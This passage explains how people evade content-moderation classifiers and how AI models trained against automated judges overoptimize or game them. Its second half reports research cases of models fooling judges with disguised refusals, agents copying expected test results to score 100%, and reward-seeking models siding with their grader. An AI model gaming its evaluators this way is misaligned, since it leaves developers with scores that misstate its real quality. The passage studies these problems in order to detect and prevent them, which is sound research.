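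These signals could help the drugs worker, because a channel's long record of health education is good evidence that its overdose video is a warning. But a new channel has no record, so it may face more suspicion than an established channel even if its message is legitimate. A traveller who changes her password and updates her profile may also look like a hijacker.

Criminals can respond by stealing or buying old accounts, so account history is only as reliable as the platform's protection against takeovers. Using account history also requires the platform to collect and keep more information about all its users.

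### Telling senders less

Platforms often refuse to say which words or signals reduce a post's reach, arguing that spammers and scammers would use the information. EFF compares this to an employer who docks an employee's pay under secret rules. It also points out that security engineers generally reject systems that depend on nobody knowing how they work.

The comparison with encryption is limited. A well-designed encryption system can have a public design because its users keep a key secret. A classifier usually has no equivalent of that key, so publishing its workings would help evaders, much as white-box access helped researchers defeat Apple's NeuralHash. Hardt and colleagues write that secrecy isn't a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can learn from the classifier's decisions, but they allow that some classifiers may not perform well without secrecy.

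EFF's stronger argument is that withholding information hurts creators more than spammers. A professional spammer can test hundreds of variants, while a creator who spent weeks on a video may lose her income without learning why. Creators respond by compiling their own lists of words they believe platforms penalize, which can increase algospeak by leading them to disguise words that no platform blocks. EFF prefers outside investigation, such as the work of Tracking Exposed, a European group that collected data through browser plug-ins to find out what platforms promoted or suppressed.

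When platforms remove a post, they often name the rule it broke. This gives honest users information they can act on without revealing the score or the threshold.

### Sharing fingerprints and leads

A banned video or user can move to another platform. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, addresses part of this problem with a shared database of fingerprints. When one member identifies a terrorist image or video, it can add the fingerprint, and other members can check their uploads against it. Each company decides what to do about a match. After the Christchurch attack, Facebook found more than 800 versions of the video and shared them through the database.

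When companies share a database of fingerprints, they don't each have to discover a known copy separately. Sharing doesn't make the fingerprints harder to evade, so an altered copy that escapes one member's matching may escape everyone's. Mistaken entries can also spread. If one company lists a news report as propaganda, several others may remove it, and its author can't inspect the database to find out why.

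Lantern lets companies share information about people's accounts as well as files. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual exploitation, launched it in 2023. Participating companies exchange signals such as email addresses, usernames and keywords connected with violations of their child-safety rules. This matters when an adult meets a child in a game and then moves the conversation to another app, because neither company sees the whole pattern on its own.

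A signal from Lantern is a lead for the receiving company to investigate, not proof of an offence. Meta said that during the pilot, links supplied by the file-hosting company Mega led it to remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts. The removals show that the leads can be useful, but not how many of the people behind those accounts later returned. Sharing signals also poses a greater privacy risk than sharing fingerprints of files, because a wrong lead can bring an innocent person under suspicion on services where they have done nothing unusual.

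### Language models as reviewers

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would move much of its review to more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that these systems use large language models. Meta says they cover languages spoken by 98% of people online and can adapt as code words, emoji meanings and slang change. It specifically wants to use them against drug sales and scams, where people keep changing tactics.

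In Meta's early tests, one system found 5,000 attempted scams a day that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta doesn't publish the baseline numbers, so readers can't calculate precision or recall from these results. The results still suggest that the systems are substantially better than the reviewers at some tasks.

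Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only after it has consistently outperformed existing methods. This is a good test of how well a system handles the posts people write now, but it is less informative about what they will write after the system starts removing posts. Before deployment, people have disguised their words to get past the old checks and have had no reason to look for the new model's weaknesses. Meta also says it will monitor systems after deployment, which will be more informative if the monitoring includes posts the model allowed.

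There is some evidence of an effect on the live platform. Meta credits its use of language models with reducing adult nudity's share of views on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But in March 2026 Meta said that its next reports would reflect the use of AI to measure how common violations are. If that change affected these figures, part of the fall could come from the new measurement method. And if the models that remove posts and the models that count the remaining violations misunderstood the same disguises, the disguised posts would stay up and also be missing from the count.

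Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) also describes using language models to take posts out of the queue for human review when the models are highly confident that the posts are harmless. This gives reviewers more time for likely violations, but a well-disguised post may never reach a reviewer who would have understood it.

### What human investigators add

Platforms can detect some evasion only by studying a whole network of accounts. In 2025, Meta found an Iranian influence operation in which some accounts posed as political scientists and other creators, and a second group amplified their posts. A classifier that judged one post at a time might have classified the posts as ordinary political opinions. The operation began targeting English-speaking audiences in the summer, and Meta disrupted it in the last quarter of the year, before it had built a real audience.

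Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes combining expert investigations, which look for new kinds of behaviour, with automated detection on a larger scale. Investigators help with the hardest part of retraining, which is finding examples that the current system misses. They can also act outside the platform, including through legal action, which is much harder for advertisers to evade than automated detection. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed over 344,000 advertisements for "nudify" apps, which create fake nude images of real people. It also sent legal demands to 46 companies that had advertised such apps.

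Investigations are slow and expensive, so platforms reserve them for organised groups and don't investigate minor cases such as a teenager respelling an insult. Platforms are also using fewer ordinary reviewers, who see a wider range of posts. TikTok's EU workforce did grow by 64 in the first half of 2026, but this followed much larger cuts (Social Media Today, 2026).

### Meta's decision to search for less

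In January 2025, Meta narrowed its automated enforcement, which had previously looked for any violation of its rules. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that the filters would now focus on illegal and severe violations, and that Meta would wait for user reports about lesser ones. He also promised to "require much higher confidence before taking down content".

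Meta changed its automated moderation in response to its own mistakes. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been wrong, not counting actions against large spam attacks. It switched off automated systems that made too many errors, raised the thresholds for removing content, and sometimes required several layers of review. Meta said that by the end of March 2025 its mistakes in the United States had fallen by half.

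In the earlier example, this is like lowering the threshold from 70 to 50. People who write acceptable posts need to do less to get them published, but more violations also get through. Drugs remain one of Meta's priorities, so the drugs worker may benefit less than someone whose jokes its systems mistake for bullying.

SMEX, a digital-rights group, points out that mistakes fell partly because less content was removed. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018.

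Precision is a better guide. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was still wrong. The December 2024 estimate was one or two in ten, so accuracy could have improved a lot or hardly at all. The two estimates also may not cover the same removals.

The effect on harmful posts is also hard to establish. Meta publishes prevalence, the estimated share of views that went to violating posts. The table shows its figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook.

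| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More such posts, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New training and procedures for the people who label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

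The share roughly tripled in 18 months, but changes in labelling make the early and late figures hard to compare. Meta accepts responsibility for part of the rise, saying in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that violent content increased on Facebook because of its efforts to reduce mistakes, and that it had since taken steps to limit this. The increase in early 2025 was small in absolute terms, at around 25 extra views in every 100,000.

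Relying on user reports also works badly for coded posts, since the people who understand them may not want to report them.

### What the reported error rates leave out

The error rates that platforms report under the EU's Digital Services Act vary too much in meaning for outsiders to use them to judge which responses work. According to Trujillo and colleagues, X reported a recall of 0.99 for the second half of 2025, Snapchat 0.95, Pinterest 0.93 and LinkedIn 0.87. These are far above Facebook's 0.52, probably because the companies counted different things.

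TikTok's figures suggest how this could happen. Its recall of 0.938 matches the share of violating content that its automated systems handled without human review in the same half-year, which Social Media Today reports was 93.8%. The match may be a coincidence, but TikTok may have calculated recall as the software's share of the violations it acted on. In that case, violating posts that nobody noticed wouldn't count as missed.

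The change to a common template in 2025 didn't make it easier to follow one company over time. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of that year, and its figure for the second half was 91.8%. Its reported removals rose from 27.8 million to about 112 million. Differences this large probably reflect a change in what TikTok counted as well as any change in its moderation.

Error rates by language would be especially useful, since people disguise content differently in each language. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead.

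Even careful sampling can miss successful evasion. To estimate recall properly, a platform has to take a random sample of all posts, including the ones its software passed, and have people label them. But a reviewer who doesn't know that "accountant" can mean a sex worker will mark a post that uses the word that way as acceptable, and the software's mistake will count as a correct decision. Meta has two people check some samples and a third settle disagreements, which helps with careless errors but not with a code that none of them knows.

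### Does deletion change what people post?

The best evidence that automated enforcement improves behaviour comes from Facebook. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, by Horta Ribeiro, Cheng (who worked at Meta) and West (2022), analysed 412 million comments by American adults from the summer of 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid a comment from anyone using the default view if its score passed one threshold, and deleted it and sent the author a warning if the score passed a higher one.

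A comment that scores just above the deletion threshold is much like one that scores just below it. If people whose comments score just above it later behave differently from people whose comments score just below it, deletion is probably the reason. The threshold didn't decide every case, because user reports could lead to deletion below it and other systems could prevent deletion above it. The researchers therefore divided the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and reduced later violations by 0.06 per person, the estimated effect of a deletion would be 0.12 fewer violations per person.

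That was in fact about the size of the effect in the first week for people without a recent violation. Similar users just below the threshold had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted, so deletion cut the number by about half. Deletion also led people to post 4.6 fewer comments, from an average of 13. The drop in commenting had largely faded after four weeks, but the drop in detected violations had not.

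In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deletion also reduced later interventions against other participants by an estimated 0.88 per thread (plausible range 0.22 to 1.53). It had no clear effect on them in longer threads.

Hiding comments had no detectable effect on anyone's later behaviour. One possible reason is that hiding, unlike deletion, came without a warning. If so, telling senders less would make enforcement less effective. But the hidden comments also had lower scores than the deleted ones, and hiding may work differently on worse comments, so the study doesn't show which difference explains the result.

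These results may be consistent with the evidence from Instagram and Roblox, where people kept finding new ways to write what the platform had blocked, even though the two seem to conflict. One possible reason is that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted only the violations that Facebook detected, so someone who learned to disguise threats would look the same in their data as someone who stopped making them.

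Disguise can't easily explain the whole effect. Other participants received no warning, and Facebook gave them no sign that the deleted comment had existed, so they had little reason to start disguising their words. More likely, removing one threat kept some of them from replying with threats of their own.

The studies also observed different people. Many threats in Facebook comments probably come from people who have lost their temper and may calm down after a warning. Kaushik and Hasan chose Roblox players whose messages the filter had masked repeatedly, and the Instagram study sampled people who were still using respelled tags.

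A platform can have both kinds of users. Suppose 900 hot-tempered users each post one violating comment a month and 100 determined users each post five. The platform can detect all 1,400. After it starts deleting them, the hot-tempered users post half as many, while the determined users post as many as before but disguise four-fifths of them. Detected violations fall by 61%, from 1,400 to 550, but actual violations fall by only 32%, to 950. Enforcement has worked, but less well than the platform's figures suggest, and just over half of the remaining violations come from the determined users.

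Facebook could measure how much this happens by sampling later comments from users on both sides of the deletion threshold, including comments its software had not flagged. The people labelling the sample would need to know the codes those users had picked up.

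## What happens when AI training optimises against a cheap judge

An automated scorer is a cheap judge that developers use in place of slower, more reliable human judgment. Training an AI model against one makes any answer that scored well more likely next time, whether or not the answer was good. A Roblox player who gets a masked word past the filter, by contrast, has to remember the trick and choose to use it again. Experiments since 2022 have repeatedly found that a model's score can keep rising after the quality of its work has started to fall.

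### How a model learns from scores

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, according to probabilities it learned from text. To train it further, developers give it a prompt, the model writes several answers, and the judge scores each one. Software then adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This process, called reinforcement learning, usually continues over thousands of prompts. In GRPO, a widely used version, an answer becomes more probable only if it scores above the average for its prompt.

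Best-of-n selection is simpler. The model writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The model doesn't change, but a larger n selects more strongly for whatever raises the score.

The judge may be a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers and predicts how highly they would rate a new one. It may also be a general-purpose language model given written guidance, such as a marking scheme or a reference answer. Developers use both to grade work that a simple program can't check, such as essays.

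Most parts of this process have a counterpart in moderation.

| Content moderation | AI training |
|---|---|
| A post | A model's answer |
| A trained classifier | A reward model or language-model judge |
| Visible feedback, such as a masked word | The score |
| Review by an expert moderator | A careful human label |
| Retraining on posts the classifier missed | Fresh labels on the model's latest answers |

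### How quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurement of the gap between score and quality. Paying people to rate enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its score as true quality. They had this model label the better answer in 100,000 pairs and used most of those labels to train much smaller reward models. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the small reward models while tracking the large one's score.

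True quality rose at first and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. This is overoptimization, in which pushing a proxy score too far lowers the quality it is meant to measure.

To say how far a model has been pushed, the researchers used the KL divergence, a measure of how much its probabilities differ from those of the starting model:

KL = average of log(p(y) / p₀(y))

Here y is an answer that the optimised model writes, p(y) is its probability under that model, and p₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. If training has not changed the model, the ratio p(y)/p₀(y) is 1 and the divergence is 0. A divergence of 4 means the model's answers are typically about 55 times as probable as they were at the start, since e⁴ is about 55. Gao and colleagues used d, the square root of the divergence.

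For best-of-n selection, they found that true quality follows

R = d(a − bd)

where a describes the early gain and b describes how quickly it turns into a loss. The divergence depends only on n, and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| d | KL divergence | Answers to choose from | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | About 6 | 0.75 |
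| 2 | 4 | About 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | About 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | About 24 million | 0 |

With these values, the answer the cheap judge scores highest out of 22,000 is no better than the one it scores highest out of six. The highest-scoring answer out of 24 million is no better than one picked at random, although its score from the cheap judge would be by far the highest of these.

For reinforcement learning, the formula is

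R = d(a − b log d)

Quality now peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is 1.36 at d = 2.7, and quality returns to zero at d = 7.4. The values of a and b differ between the two methods, so these figures can't be compared with the table. In the experiments, it took a much larger divergence to improve the answers, and to make them worse, with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n selection.

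The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality fell more slowly. Training on more labelled comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model was hardly better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in quality to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training examples, for instance, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores long after extra words have stopped helping. Classifiers fail on unfamiliar posts for much the same reason. Random error in the judge can't explain the fall. If a score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, both normally distributed and equally variable, half of any increase in the score is real, so quality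 rises more slowly than the score but never drops.

Overoptimization also happens in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that adjust a model directly from people's choices, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted those results. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality, but didn't stop overoptimization and may have made it worse.

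The main weakness of the original experiment is that it used another, larger reward model as its standard of quality, so bad answers that both models overrated would have counted as good. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and that the formulas might not hold for stronger ones.

### Judges that a model can talk round

Newer models can manipulate a judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used its scores to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained three small language models against those judges.

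Most models trained against judges that gave a score immediately eventually received 9 out of 9 from their own judge, even on new prompts, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b collapsed. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and collapsed later. Giving a judge marking schemes written by gpt-oss-120b didn't prevent the collapse either.

Other judges, which wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, at first appeared to solve the problem, because the models trained against them also kept scoring higher with gpt-oss-120b. But the researchers read the answers and found that one model had learned to decline the task and surround its refusal with text that led the judge to accept the refusal as correct. It did this consistently in more than 100 examples. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn against the pattern, but it still gave these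 answers high scores.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated the model's answers above those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This put the 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5. It scored lower, 39%, on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another model, which the researchers trained with a judge that compares answers in pairs, scored 86% on those prompts by similar means.

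A measurement like the one by Gao and colleagues would have recorded this as a success, because the supposedly reliable score kept rising. The result didn't appear with every model, as the two other starting models did less well on Arena-Hard. It also depended on the judge's training, since judges that had not first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning led to the usual collapse. Perhaps the small judge picked up the large judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so a trick that worked on the small one also worked on the large one.

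Some models get a perfect score without persuading a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes AI agents, in a system meant to improve itself, that copied the expected results from files they found. Across six sets of tests, the runs with copying all reported 100%, while runs without cheating scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

### Which weakness a model finds first

A judge may have many weaknesses that a model never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one a model would exploit first. They trained a small language model on maths problems, using language-model judges that compared its answers with the correct ones. Such judges sometimes accept a response that contains no solution. The researchers measured how often each judge accepted each of 14 kinds of worthless response, and how often the model wrote each kind before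 training.

They multiplied these two rates by the number of responses in a training step to get what they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × f

On average, a trick earns N × p × f rewards per step, where N is the number of responses per step, p is the share that use the trick, and f is the share of those that the judge accepts. There were 256 responses per step, so a trick that the model uses 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about six rewards. A trick that the model uses only 0.3% of the time earns fewer than one, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

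The model learned to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time it started with the trick that had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted that trick in only six of those runs, and the model's habits alone in two. Testing a judge without looking at the model is therefore a poor way to predict what will go wrong. Similarly, a gap in a moderation word list does no harm until someone types a spelling the list misses.

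The model almost never wrote these kinds of worthless response on its own (19 of its first 174,760), so the researchers planted examples in an earlier stage of training. The examples usually made up about a quarter of the material at that stage. In six further runs they made up only 3–3.8%, and exposure still identified the first trick every time. In three runs without planted examples, nothing went wrong in 300 steps. The experiment is therefore good evidence of which weakness a model exploits first, but weak evidence of how often this happens without planted examples.

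Difficulty mattered a great deal. Among the runs with planted examples, exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 that used hard problems and in none of the 12 that used easy ones. GRPO's comparison within each group probably explains much of this. With eight answers to a problem, the boost that an accepted answer receives is

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

where q is the share of answers that the judge accepts. When it accepts 20%, as it did for the hard problems, the boost is about 1.9. When it accepts 64%, as for the easy ones, the boost is about 0.7. A trick pays best when honest attempts mostly fail. The same goes for moderation, since someone whose posts already appear unaltered has little reason to disguise them.

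### Models that side with their grader

In the maths experiment, tricks spread because that particular judge accepted them. A model might also learn a more general strategy, such as working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking and describe a way to measure it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026).

The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python, while the company's leaders preferred ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then did the same programming tasks.

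The measure, called the grader gap, is the share of list comprehensions in the first copy's work minus the share in the second's. If the shares were 70% and 25%, for example, the gap would be 45 percentage points. A model that followed the grader would have a positive gap, one that followed the company's leaders would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains why the second authority is essential. A model that had read only about the grader might use list comprehensions because it assumed that users wanted them too.

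The grader gap grew between the early and late stages of training. The gaps stayed small when the documents described conflicts between other authorities, such as users and the company's leaders. The effect also appeared in tests of honesty. In one test, a model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool that it needed to finish its task, and in another it was under pressure to falsify a report. The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had read about the grader in the documents, while the early version's hardly did.

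The researchers checked the method on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had deliberately trained to exploit its graders. The gap was 86 points. Even the unmodified model, which OpenAI has released to the public, had a gap of 33 points.

The rise during training was seen in a single run of one company's model, so other models may not show it. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was only a course project, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model more inclined to side with its grader.

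### Why unrewarded traits can spread

Reward-seeking can become more common even if no judge ever rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, from evolutionary biology, to describe how this happens. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's share = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it. The factor by which training multiplies an answer's frequency is w, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when z and w tend to be high together.

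Suppose 20% of a model's answers use headings. The reward formula gives no credit for headings, but they are more common in better answers, so training multiplies the weight of answers with headings by w = 1.5 and leaves the others at w = 1. The covariance between w and having headings is 0.08, and the average of w is 1.1. Dividing the first by the second gives a rise of 7.3 percentage points, so 27.3% of answers now have headings. In a simulation small enough to calculate exactly, traits that went with quality became more common and traits that went against it became less common, although the reward formula included none of them.

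Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and tested the framework on several models and training set-ups. If developers know which pressure is spreading an unwanted trait, they can change that pressure instead of penalising the trait after it appears.

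An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests one such pressure. Training reinforces a habit that works in only one kind of task only when that task comes up, whereas reasoning about how to get a high score can help in every task. More varied training should therefore favour reward-seeking. In the toy model, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare at the start. This could explain the trend in o3, but Højmark and colleagues didn't vary the mix of tasks, so their results don't test this explanation.

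### Fresh labels

The obvious remedy is to retrain the judge on recent answers, much as platforms retrain their classifiers. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add bd log k to true quality. For reinforcement learning with a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 4, splitting one long round into four short ones would raise true quality from 1.23 to 4.

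This large gain has been predicted but not measured. The prediction assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances covered in each round add together. The formula must also fail for very large k, because otherwise quality could rise without limit.

Simply collecting more labels has diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on choices made by a much larger one, and found that performance grows roughly in proportion to

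√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the permitted divergence from the starting model. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If labels are the limit, increasing them from 10,000 to 100 million doubles log M and improves performance by only about 41%. If divergence is the limit, more labels don't help at all. The formula doesn't distinguish old labels from new ones, so it leaves open whether labels on a model's latest answers are worth more than the same number collected at the start.

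### Limits on drift

Developers can also subtract a penalty from the score in proportion to the KL divergence, which discourages the model from moving far from where it started. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this had much the same effect on true quality as stopping early, and quality at any given divergence was no better than without a penalty. A penalty also didn't prevent the collapse in experiments by Liu and colleagues.

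*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) measured how much a penalty limits a model's response to a change in its reward model. The researchers edited a reward model to give higher scores to certain kinds of formatting, then trained with three sizes of penalty, the largest four times the smallest. A larger penalty didn't change how quickly the model began to respond, but it did reduce how much formatting the model eventually added. On their fitted curve, a fourfold increase in the penalty cuts the eventual response by about 47%, whereas theory predicts 75%.

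A limit on drift is still useful to a developer who knows roughly where quality peaks. In the best-of-n example, stopping at d = 1 gives up a quarter of the possible gain but avoids the later fall in quality. But finding the peak requires a measure of quality more reliable than the judge.

### Several judges, or a sturdier one

If two judges each accepted a worthless answer 10% of the time and their errors were independent, both would accept it only 1% of the time. The success of Liu's model with GPT-4.1 suggests that judges' errors are often far from independent. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so judges from different companies might share fewer errors.

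Lyu's judges differed greatly in how often they accepted tricks. One called xVerify, with only half a billion parameters, accepted each of the 14 tricks on at most 0.4% of problems, and no model learned to exploit it. A general-purpose judge about 70 times its size accepted one of the tricks 85% of the time. Requiring approval from a judge like xVerify should therefore block many tricks, though neither team trained a model against several judges at once. xVerify's task is also narrow, because it only has to compare a mathematical answer with a known one, and an essay has no known answer to compare with.

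Fixing one weakness at a time achieved little. In four of Lyu's runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected one trick. When they blocked the trick that had taken over in the original run, exploitation began with a different trick, only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original 300-step run. When they blocked the trick that the judge accepted most often, the original trick still took over. Instagram's users reacted similarly when the platform blocked a tag.

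### Audits by people

Reading the answers was the most effective check in these experiments. It exposed a trick that had fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. It needn't take long, because if a trick appears in 5% of answers, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one example.

Automated validation can't replace this if it relies on the same judge. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) used a model's scores on prompts it had not trained on as its main evidence that the improvement was general, but those scores came from the judge used in training. Such a test can show that the model does well on new prompts, but any weakness in the judge affects the test too. Liu's models still received near-perfect scores from their own judges on new prompts after their real quality had collapsed.

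Checking the judge against a few human labels can also give false confidence. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers adjusted a judge's instructions until its verdicts matched the human labels on 80% of a set of 15 cases. On the full set of 54, only 51.9% matched.

An audit before training can show people where to look. Lyu and colleagues estimated the model's habits from 4,000 responses, about 5% of the number in one training run. But their method predicts only the first trick. In several runs, a different trick later replaced it, usually one the judge accepted more often, so developers would need to repeat the audit as the model changes.

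A model that exploits its judge is harder to detect when it hides what it is doing. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released such a model so that researchers could practise on it. It is a copy of one that four teams had investigated in an earlier exercise, and methods from that exercise have since helped in audits of models intended for release. This shows that developers found the methods useful, but it doesn't show how often such an audit would miss a problem.

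### How far moderation is a guide

Unlike people who disguise their posts, a model in training doesn't have to stay understandable to readers unless the judge requires it. Neither the worthless maths responses nor the refusals that won the creative-writing contest would have been any use to a reader.

In a small project, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small model score its own answers and used the scores as its reward. By the end of 60 runs, some versions wrote hyphenated nonsense, and at least one said its own answer deserved full marks. Others stayed coherent but took on odd personalities. Experience with moderation probably leads us to underestimate how far a model's answers can drift from anything useful.

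Training also gets much better feedback than most users do. A TikTok creator who sees a low view count has to guess whether a rule was involved. In Lyu's experiment, the judge scored 76,800 responses in each run, and a trick took over after it had been rewarded 234 to 804 times. A person who tried that many times would learn which version worked, but few people have the patience. When one Roblox player finds a loophole, others have to hear about it before they can use it, whereas a change to a model affects every later answer.

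Training can reinforce an answer only if the judge actually rewards it, but a trained model, like a person, can act on mistaken beliefs about the rules. The graders in Højmark's documents were fictional, and the models changed their code to suit them, much as TikTok creators wrote "fake body" on their videos for software that may never have read it. Traits that spread only because they accompany good answers are also a little like superstitions, although they need not involve any belief.

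The theory of strategic classification fits people better than it fits AI training, because people give up when a disguise takes too much effort. Effort doesn't limit a model in training, so the only comparable limit is whatever penalty the developer sets for drifting from the original model.

Developers have one large advantage over platforms because they control the model as well as the judge. They can read any answer, compare it with earlier ones, and restart training with a different judge from a version that predates the problem. A platform can't do any of this with its users. A stricter judge in training also places no burden on honest authors, but if it rejects good answers, the model will learn to stop writing them.

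This advantage depends on being able to recognise a bad answer. It is easy to see that a refusal is not an essay, but much harder to notice a subtle flaw in a long program or an unfamiliar proof. A reviewer who misses such a flaw is like a moderator who takes "accountant" literally when the poster means a sex worker.
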